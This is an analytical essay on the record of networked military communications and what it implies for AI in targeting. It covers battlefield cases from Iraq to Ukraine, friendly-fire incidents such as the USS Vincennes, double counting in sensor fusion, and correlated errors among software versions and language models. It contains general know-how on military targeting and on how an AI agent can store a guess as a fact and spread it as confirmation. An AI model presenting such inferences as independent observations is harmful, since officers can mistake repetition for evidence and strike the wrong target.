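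Evidence from ground operations is more mixed. Government Executive's *Contrasting rescue missions show effects of networked military communications* (2007) describes another RAND study, which compared two attempts to rescue helicopter crews. Eighteen Americans died in Mogadishu in 1993, and none died near Tal Afar in Iraq in 2004, where the troops had networked digital communications. The enemies, towns and rescue forces all differed, so the comparison can't isolate how much the network contributed. Bonds, Peters and colleagues (2012) concluded more broadly in *Army Network-Enabled Operations* that networked information had given US forces a "tremendous advantage" in major combat by letting them move faster and attack more aggressively.

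### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq was the theory's first large test on the ground. American headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth of their counterparts in the 1991 Gulf War, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004). Yet Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, a battalion commander at a Euphrates bridge that the Army called Objective Peach, knew almost nothing about the enemy. He had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. He learned of one Iraqi brigade from an intercepted message, but three attacked before dawn on 3 April, with at least 5,000 soldiers and about 100 tanks and armoured carriers.

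Marcone's battalion won because of better training and firepower, air support, and Iraqi incompetence. But RAND researchers who studied the campaign found the same ignorance throughout the front line. Divisions and higher headquarters saw enough of the battlefield, while the commanders who met the enemy first said they had "terrible situational awareness".

The immediate cause was poor communications. Images and other large files travelled over microwave relays that worked only when they were stationary and in line of sight, and the advance was too fast for them. The Third Infantry Division, Marcone's division, twice moved more than 350 kilometres in less than 80 hours, and its after-action report concluded that equipment that could not work on the move soon became ineffective. One brigade's computers locked up for ten to twelve hours at a time. In three cases, Iraqis attacked American vehicles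 that had stopped to receive intelligence. Headquarters, by contrast, received so much sensor data that staff sometimes had to stop accepting it.

The division's report, in a copy hosted by StrategyPage, ranks the much simpler Blue Force Tracker as the most successful command system of the campaign. It used satellites to report the positions of at least 2,500 friendly vehicles and to carry text messages, and it kept working as the vehicles moved. Units that had lost every other link sometimes received their orders through it.

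On the ground, the first premise often failed because information did not reach the units that needed it, which left the later premises largely untested. The network did better in the air. Cebrowski told MIT Technology Review that more than half of air sorties took off without a target and received one in flight. Other defenders blamed the Army's hierarchy, in which data went up to commanders and orders came back down. They pointed to Afghanistan in 2001, where a pilot reported lights in the mountains on a special forces web page. A nearby team confirmed that the lights belonged to a Taliban convoy and found a Navy plane to bomb it within minutes. This is a good example of self-synchronisation, but it is a single anecdote about a small force that faced little resistance.

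One part of network-centric warfare, the idea that information could replace mass, did badly in Iraq. Some reformers wanted lighter forces to use information to avoid the fights for which armies had needed tanks. At Objective Peach, a battalion never received that information, and its tanks helped it survive. Cebrowski replied that heavy armour only moves the weakness to the long supply convoys that tanks need, which an enemy can attack. He was right about the convoys, but an army still needs some protection for when the network fails.

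### Millennium Challenge, 2002

The US military had already seen a warning the summer before, in an exercise called Millennium Challenge. The exercise cost about $250 million and combined live troops with a computer simulation to test fast, networked operations against a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He expected the Americans to listen to his radios or destroy them, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and signalled to aircraft with lights. When the American fleet approached, he struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the fleet lost more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

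The organisers refloated the fleet, carried on, and restricted what Van Riper's forces could do. He gave up his command in protest, saying they had scripted the result. They had a practical reason to continue, since thousands of live troops were waiting to train. The simulated ships were also closer to shore than an admiral might place them in a real war. For both reasons, the sinking is weak evidence about how a real fleet would fare.

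The more serious failure was in the testing, because the organisers could not claim to have proved a concept after limiting the enemy's ability to defeat it. But the exercise also exposed a gap in the theory, since a network of sensors gives much less warning of an opponent who transmits little and acts unexpectedly. Van Riper's forces coordinated a large attack without a modern network because they had a plan, knew his intent and could act on a simple signal, so shared data is evidently not the only route to self-synchronisation.

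### Lebanon, 2006

Israel fought Hezbollah for 34 days in 2006 with excellent sensors, precision weapons and a new doctrine, influenced by American ideas, of disrupting an enemy's whole system with accurate strikes. Hezbollah still fired about 4,000 rockets and kept firing until the ceasefire. The Winograd Commission, which the Israeli government appointed to review the war, reported in 2008 that Israel had gone to war without a clear plan and had not clearly won. It found serious failings among political leaders, senior commanders and the ground forces.

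Most of these failings had little to do with networks. Years of policing the Palestinian territories had left many units poorly trained for a conventional battle, and many officers found the new doctrine hard to understand. Few ground units yet had the army's new digital command system, so the war was only a limited test of such a system. Secrecy also kept intelligence about some of Hezbollah's bunkers from the battalions that fought near them, a problem that more bandwidth would not have solved.

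Two criticisms do apply to the idea of networked forces. Some commanders directed the fighting from screens in the rear, and other officers complained that they had lost touch with conditions at the front. The army also expected precise strikes to make a large ground operation unnecessary, but Hezbollah's short-range rockets were small, numerous and well hidden. Its local units could keep firing without orders from above, so attacking the links between them achieved less than the doctrine promised.

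### Future Combat Systems

The Army's largest investment in the theory was Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles, drones and sensors on a common network. Lighter vehicles that could fly in cargo planes would largely replace heavy tanks, and their crews would rely on information to avoid heavy fire. In 2004 the Army expected to need at least 31 million lines of code and to have a working "system of systems" by 2014. Stuart Johnson of the National Defense University told MIT Technology Review that if the network failed, the Army would be left with "small, less capable battle platforms that are more vulnerable".

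The Army's cost estimate rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion, and independent estimates were higher. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, and the programme ended after the Army had spent $18 billion to $20 billion.

Procurement explains much of the waste. The Army committed itself to the whole family before many of the technologies were ready, and each delay in one part held up others. Buying systems separately can also cause problems. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) reports that the Air Force's F-22 and F-35 fighters could not exchange data, partly because each came with its own communications. Doubts about the idea itself also contributed to the cancellation. Roadside bombs were killing soldiers in lightly protected vehicles in Iraq, and a network could not warn crews about bombs that no sensor had found. Gates doubted that better awareness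 would make up for thinner armour.

### Ukraine under jamming

The links failed in Iraq with little enemy interference, but in Ukraine Russian forces jam them every day. Daniel Patt, an American defence researcher, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, at first hit about 70 per cent of its targets in Ukraine, but that the rate fell to 6 per cent within weeks. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare.

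Both sides responded by making weapons depend less on the network. They changed radio frequencies often, flew drones on long fibre-optic cables that radio jamming cannot affect, and added software that can guide a drone through the last part of its flight on its own. Ukrainian units still value Delta, their shared map, and a unit may use shared data to choose where to look, then strike with a weapon that needs no link. This experience also makes bandwidth a weaker excuse for the failures in Iraq. Engineers can fix a relay that works only when parked, but a capable enemy will keep creating new bandwidth shortages, so the need for constant connection is a flaw in the concept itself.

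### Early Maven in Somalia

These cases provide little evidence about AI in targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, Shabibi (2026) looked for such evidence in Somalia. Project Maven's computer-vision software arrived there in December 2017, years before the Maven platform reached its present size. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after.

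Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites Airwars counts of 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the first period, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the second. The rise in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five, but one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so the difference could easily be chance.

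Many other things changed around the same time, any of which could have increased both strikes and deaths. The Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, dropped a requirement for near certainty that civilians would be safe, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and there is no comparison with a similar place that had the same new rules but no Maven.

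The records are also limited because the main organization collecting them changed during the second period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. Official figures don't provide a better check. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, although the command's own documents listed allegations that attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

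The figures therefore do not show that Maven caused the deaths, but they do count against confident claims that it made targeting safer, since nobody has produced evidence of that from Somalia. Deaths per strike are also an incomplete measure, because one of Maven's aims was to find more targets. If it succeeded, it led to some of the additional strikes and the deaths they caused.

An attack in Syria shows how a detection can lead to harm without any fault in the network. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the network delivered the report in time, but neither identified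 the people inside.

### What carries over to AI

The Link 16 pilots gained so much partly because they changed their tactics to use what they could now see. A headquarters that adds AI recommendations but keeps the same chain of approval may gain far less, so trials should test new procedures along with the software. Trials should also include an opponent who is free to jam, deceive and win. An exercise that measures only how fast a staff can process targets would not have revealed the problems in Iraq or in Millennium Challenge.

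People once hoped that information could replace armour, and some now hope it can replace staff, as in the XVIII Airborne Corps's 20-person targeting cell. If an army cuts its staff to that level, it will have no one to take over the work when the software or its links fail. The Army cancelled Future Combat Systems before it had given up its tanks, so it still had them to fall back on. Targeting staff may be easier to cut than tanks, but replacing experienced officers takes years.

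Other lessons apply less well to AI. Commanders in Qatar turned away sensor data because they had too few people to examine it, and AI is good at that kind of sorting. It might have found the other two Iraqi brigades, though Marcone would still have needed a working link to hear about them. The collapse of Future Combat Systems is also weak evidence about whether armed forces can build useful AI command software. Maven started with commercial products and is already in wide use.

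The greatest difference between Link 16 and a network of AI models is the kind of information they carry. Link 16 mainly carried positions and speeds, which another radar could often check within seconds. AI models also supply judgements, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, and these may be much harder to check. Wrong information killed people in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft, but ground troops more often complained of missing information. Marcone knew how little he had been told, so he put his battalion in a defensive position. An officer who receives a confident but false identification has no such reason to be careful. The Link 16 kill ratios don't show how often AI would mislead officers in this way. Finding out would take a similar trial of forces with and without the AI, in which the testers also recorded every wrong identification and how the crews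 responded.

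## Errors that spread through a shared picture

An officer who doubts an identification will usually look for a second source. A network makes second sources easy to find, but several of them may have drawn on the same original report, so the officer mistakes repetition for independent confirmation. Engineers call this double counting, and it can make a weak report seem nearly certain even when every sensor and link works as designed.

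### One report by three routes

Suppose an aircraft approaches a fleet in an area where one in ten such aircraft is hostile, so the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 9. A radar operator reports that it is flying like an attacker. Operators are nine times as likely to send such a report about a hostile aircraft as about a harmless one. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies the earlier odds by that ratio. The odds that the aircraft is hostile become 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance.

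The report goes to the fleet's command centre over a data link. It also goes to a headquarters, which puts it in an intelligence summary, and to an allied ship, which sends it on as its own track. If the command centre treats the three messages as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by nine three times. They become 729 to 9, or 81 to 1, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile appears to be about 99 per cent. That figure might well lead a commander to fire who would never do so at 50 per cent.

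The calculation would be correct if three radars had each detected the aircraft and their operators had judged it separately, so the commander cannot tell from the figure alone whether the evidence is strong. Many real reports are only partly independent. Two analysts who study the same blurred photograph make separate judgements, but the blur may mislead both, so the correct figure lies somewhere between 50 and 99 per cent. Repetition can also falsely reassure people, because if the first report calls an attacker friendly, every copy makes the attacker look safer.

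### Keeping track of where data came from

The problem gets worse when reports travel in a circle. *State Estimation* (2026), a technical text, describes networked machines that take turns sending each other their estimates and merge whatever they receive as if it were new. Suppose two ships each measure the position of an anchored boat with a typical error of 1 kilometre. Precision is one divided by the square of the typical error, so each measurement has a precision of 1. Merging independent estimates adds their precisions. When the first ship sends its estimate to the second, the second correctly reaches a precision of 2. It sends this back, and the first ship adds it to its own 1 to get 3, counting its own measurement twice. Further exchanges give 5, 8, 13 and 21. After six messages, the first ship calculates a typical error of about 220 metres, but the correct figure for the two measurements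 combined is about 710 metres.

False precision also makes a mistake hard to correct. If the first ship takes a new measurement as good as its original one, that measurement gets a weight of 1/22 in the merged estimate instead of the correct 1/3, so accurate new data barely moves the track.

Fusion engineers therefore try to record where each piece of data came from. If a measurement carries a label naming its sensor and time, the software can recognise a copy and discard it. The rules that make one unit responsible for reporting each track are also meant to prevent duplicates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that machines exchange the difference between a sensor's measurement and the system's prediction, instead of a finished estimate, because these differences overlap less between machines. It also recommends comparing a system's estimated errors with its actual errors,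 since a persistent mismatch suggests an overlooked shared source. But labels take up bandwidth, and an intelligence agency may remove them to protect an informant, so recipients cannot tell whether two reports came from the same person.

When nobody knows how far two estimates overlap, engineers can use a cautious method called covariance intersection. Ordinary fusion adds the two precisions in full. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them, with weights that add up to one:

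1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

Here A and B are the variances of the two estimates, P is the variance of the result, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which both estimates have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion produces a variance of 0.5, which is too low if one estimate is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection produces a variance of 1 whatever the weight, so a copy adds no precision.

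The drawback is that covariance intersection may also add no confidence when the confirmation is real. If the two estimates were independent, the correct variance was 0.5, and the cautious method has lost half the precision. Combining sensors this way can still help when they have different strengths. Suppose one radar has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives 1.6 in both directions, which is much better than the 4 in each radar's weaker direction, though ordinary fusion would give 0.8. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) classes this as conservative fusion, which guarantees that the estimated error is not too small. The paper's own method uses what engineers know about the errors that the estimates share.

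Caution about identity can do more harm than caution about position. A similar rule for identities would average the three messages about the aircraft and leave the chance that it is hostile at 50 per cent. This is right if the messages are copies of one report, but the rule would also give 50 per cent if three independent radar crews had reported an attack, and a ship that waited for more evidence might be hit. Cautious merging also can't correct a mistake in the original report. The guarantee holds only if each input states its own error accurately, and a crew that has mistaken an airliner for a fighter usually doesn't know it has made an error.

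### The missile alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre, at its backup site and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The fault was that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. The links beyond those computers worked normally, so they delivered the false warning just as they would have delivered a real one.

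Four command centres showed the same false missile warning because they were all displaying NORAD's output, which contained test data. Their agreement therefore added no evidence of an attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. The alarm ended within minutes because officers could contact the radar and satellite stations directly. Those stations had detected no launches, and their reports could settle the matter because the test data had never passed through them. NORAD later built a separate site for testing its software.

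### The track number on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 as it climbed away from Bandar Abbas, Iran, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, the first error arose on the cruiser. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. The cruiser received a military code, probably from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and an operator mistakenly assigned it to the airliner. The cruiser's captain, William Rogers, then heard that an Iranian F-14 was approaching.

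The next error involved a track number. The cruiser had been tracking the airliner as 4474, and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, as 4131. The cruiser's computer matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept the frigate's number and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards a carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Captain Rogers asked about 4474, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the jet, but the cruiser's own radar showed the airliner climbing at about 360 knots. The computer had fused the tracks correctly, but Rogers was still using the old number.

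Commander David Carlson of the frigate Sides had also received the label identifying the aircraft as an F-14. He pointed his missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but it did not respond. It also gave off none of an F-14's usual signals and kept climbing, so Carlson correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He assumed that the cruiser's superior radar gave Rogers a better picture than his own, so he did not share his conclusion with him. The cruiser broadcast ten warnings to the aircraft on distress frequencies, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that the airline pilot was using for much of the flight.

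The track number explains only part of the disaster. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had entered Iranian waters to do so. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, his crew thought the aircraft was leading a coordinated attack, which made every ambiguous signal look more threatening. The original investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put more weight on stress and on people fitting the data to the attack they expected. A crew in that state might have fired even if the number had never changed, although a report that the aircraft was climbing would have given Rogers a reason to hesitate.

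### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, Fox News reported, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but it found serious failures in identification, in the links between units and in how the batteries operated.

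The military IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. Software classified one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. A battery with good links could have compared its track with those of other radars, but the Board found that the links, and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, were "simply not there". Even a battery's connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. In the Tornado's case, the British inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) recounts that the aircraft's transponder also failed to identify it as friendly.

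Operators had little chance to catch the mistake because the batteries worked largely automatically and the Army had trained them to trust the software. Such training encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow to judge each target. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

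The Board recommended better identification, better shared awareness and more operator control. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or deaths. If a battery without a communications link had waited for confirmation before firing, it might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through.

### USS Gettysburg in 2024

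On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also nearly hit a second F/A-18F. The strike group had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen and was defending itself against their drones and missiles.

The cruiser lacked several kinds of information that should have identified the jets. Navy investigators found that Link 16 had "noticeably degraded" in the preceding weeks, with regular outages, and that the IFF equipment had also been failing (Air Force Times, 2025). Task & Purpose reported deficiencies in the Precise Participant Location and Identification system, which friendly units use to report their own positions. That night, a helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on an E-2D surveillance plane malfunctioned.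 The returning jets appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser's screens (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

If operators aren't told that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment is broken, they can mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If working equipment would get a reply from 99 per cent of friendly aircraft and from no enemies, silence is 100 times likelier from an enemy than from a friend. It would raise a 10 per cent chance that an aircraft is an enemy to about 92 per cent (odds of 1 to 9 become 100 to 9). If the equipment is broken, friends and enemies are equally silent, and the chance should stay at 10 per cent. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the cruiser changed watches as the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF system had malfunctioned. They could have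 treated silence as strong evidence of an enemy when it was almost no evidence at all.

Investigators found "multiple data points" indicating that the aircraft were friendly, but members of the watch did not understand the plan for the jets' return. A crew that knows the plan can use it to identify aircraft even when the radios fail. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who speak up firmly when they see a mistake. This is consistent with the equipment failures, since a crew most needs its training when equipment fails.

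The correction was also slow to reach the people firing. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word of possible friendly fire spread through command channels while the cruiser could still fire, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

During the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026. All six crew members survived. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed this and attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* also lists all three as lost to friendly fire.

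The cause is much less certain. Unnamed officials told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that both types of aircraft carry IFF. Wrong codes or a malfunction could explain a failed identification, but Western procedures would then normally require the pilot to look at the target before firing. Central Command declined to comment on the reports during its investigation. No public evidence shows whether a link contributed, either by carrying a false identification or by failing to carry a true one, and none shows that AI was involved.

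An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and the pilot survived. US Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

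### Why more links can help or harm

These accidents suggest opposite remedies. In 1979 a link spread false data, while the Patriot crews and the Gettysburg needed information that their links did not deliver. The Vincennes had both problems, because its false F-14 label reached the frigate and the frigate's doubts did not reach the Vincennes. Cutting links to contain errors would make cases like the Gettysburg more common, but adding links without recording sources would create more ways to count the same report twice.

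The cases cannot show which danger is greater. Investigators study aircraft that were shot down, but they seldom study aircraft that were spared because a data link identified them in time, and there may have been many of those. They also do not usually investigate a false report that appeared on three screens if nobody acted on it.

The value of a new link depends on where its information comes from. A surveillance plane would have given the Patriot battery a real check if it had tracked the Tornado with its own radar, but not if it was only displaying the battery's own track. Crews also need to know when a link is down, because an empty screen can mean that there is nothing to report, that the link has failed or that nobody has looked.

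### When an AI summary stores a guess as a fact

The messages that misled the crew of the Vincennes were short and had a fixed format: a code, a track number and a speed. AI agents also exchange ordinary prose, which makes repetition harder to detect. Software can recognise two copies of a track by their matching numbers and times, but two differently worded summaries of one report look like two reports. Covariance intersection can't be used on these summaries because it requires a variance, which prose doesn't supply.

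Prose also makes it easy to mix what a sensor detected with what someone concluded from it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains the common operating picture for a group of ships. When the watch changes, the agent passes on its inferences together with the observations, without marking which is which. The relieving officer receives a fuller picture but cannot judge how far to rely on it. Because the software version has not changed, the usual procedures do not call for a new test.

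Suppose a radar detects a boat leaving a harbour at 02:10 and loses it at 02:40. An agent infers that the boat is heading for a convoy and stores the sentence "hostile boat approaching convoy". An hour later, a second agent treats this sentence as an observation and sends a drone to look. The drone's camera shows a small, blurred vessel. The second agent, with the stored sentence as context, labels the vessel an attack boat and records the label as confirmation. The drone supplied new evidence, but much of the confidence in the label comes from the first agent's guess. An officer who looks for a second source will find the label and may think it is independent of that guess.

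Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more credible each time an agent relays it, and that whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Nobody has yet published tests of this problem in a working command network, so they base their argument on the known properties of agents and on research outside the military. People also spread errors this way, which is why intelligence services train analysts to separate evidence from judgement. An agent that rewrites the shared picture all day can do so far more often, and in fluent sentences with no sign of doubt.

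The remedy is to label each stored item with its source and whether it is an observation or an inference, much as engineers label radar measurements. The software has to write this label when it creates the item, because the information may be impossible to reconstruct later. Richard and colleagues find that developers rarely build systems that do this. The labels would also help people correct errors. If the boat turns out to be a fishing vessel, someone must find every summary and recommendation that relied on the first guess. Otherwise, old entries can remain alongside their replacements, and outdated intelligence reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

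AI summaries could also prevent some of these accidents. The Gettysburg's new watch would have learned from a good handover note that the IFF system was broken and that friendly jets were on their way back. The note would have had to keep the fault together with any identification that depended on it. A summary shortened to "unknown aircraft approaching, no IFF reply" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the fault that explained the missing reply.

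## Failures that strike many systems at once

False labels spread from crew to crew along links, but systems that run the same software can fail together even if they aren't linked. The size of a failure therefore depends on both what the systems share and how they are connected.

### Three ways to lose ten systems

Failures are independent when one system's failure does not change the chance that another fails, as when a bearing wears out in one radar and a lorry hits another. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a supplier, as when the same faulty update stops two radars. In a cascade, one part's failure makes the next fail. A small cascade occurs if one radar stops and the other overheats while covering both sectors.

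Suppose a force has ten systems, each of which fails on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from one shared cause, such as an update that all ten receive. That cause stops all ten systems on 0.1 per cent of days, or about once every three years. Each system still fails on 1 per cent of days, so the average number of failures stays the same, at one every ten days.

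The force would find this change hard to notice. The share of days with at least one failure falls slightly, from 9.6 to 8.7 per cent, because some failures now happen together. Adding a second system cuts the chance of losing every system from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 925, but adding the other eight only lowers it to 1 in 1,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from the US space agency NASA, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot show that programs fail independently at the very high reliability needed when lives are at stake. Nobody could run enough trials to confirm a probability as small as 10⁻²⁰.

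The simplest model of a cascade uses one number, R, the average number of further failures each failure triggers. One failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. The expected total is 1 + R + R² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. That gives 2 failures when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a real cascade could continue until no systems were left to fail.

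When R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is close to 1, a small increase in it can make cascades much larger. Suppose 20 systems depend on each system, and each of those 20 has a 4.5 per cent chance of failing if the system it depends on fails. R is then 0.9, and the expected total is 10 failures. If designers add two more dependent systems to each, R rises to 0.99 and the expected total to 100, although no single new link looks dangerous. Cascades also vary widely in size. When R is 0.9, about 40 per cent stop at the first failure, while a few go far beyond ten. A force could therefore see many small faults die out before it met a large one. The model is crude, because R changes during a real cascade. It falls when operators step in and rises when the surviving systems take on extra work.

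Cutting links between systems can stop a failure from cascading, but it doesn't remove a cause of failure that the systems share. Engineers have usually tried to reduce shared causes by making the systems different from one another.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. Its users hope that different people will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on a simplified missile defence problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each program had to read radar reflections, decide whether they came from a threat and, if so, signal to launch an interceptor.

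Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

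About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three radar points lay on a straight line but overlooked one possible arrangement. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. A more likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

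The separate programs were still useful. An average single program failed in about 700 cases per million. The published counts imply that if three of the programs were chosen at random, two or more would fail together, and so outvote any right answer, in about 37 cases per million. With three independent programs, this would happen in only about one. Voting therefore made failure about 19 times rarer, instead of the more than 600 times expected from independent programs.

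The programs were short, none much over 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of misstating the experiment's methods and findings.

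### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Buying AI models from several companies today reflects the same hope that the systems won't all fail at once. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

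| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. So if a force replaces several mediocre models with excellent ones, it will probably get fewer errors overall, but all the models may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

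Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A buyer who chose these models for variety would have got almost none, and could not have known this from how the models were labelled.

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark the answers of less accurate models, it scored them too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. An armed force that used one language model to review another's target summaries could have the same problem.

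These figures come from exam questions, so they cannot be applied directly to recognising missile launchers or summarising intelligence. Comparing the models' agreement with chance is also a weak test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. The results are evidence that changing supplier does not guarantee independence, but they are a poor measure of how much independence a military buyer would get.

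### Why everyone may choose the same model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in 2021 with a model of two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. They proved that using the algorithm can be the best choice for each firm whatever the other does, even when the two would make better hires overall if both used their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list. If it ranked the applicants itself, it might spot someone the algorithm underrated.

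A simpler military example has the same conflict between individual and joint interests. Suppose two headquarters watch the same area, each with its own model that misses 10 per cent of missile launchers. If the misses are independent, both headquarters miss the same launcher 1 per cent of the time. Both then adopt a new model that misses only 5 per cent. Each headquarters halves its own misses, but they now miss the same launchers, so the share missed by both rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Each made a reasonable choice, and only someone responsible for both would have a reason to object.

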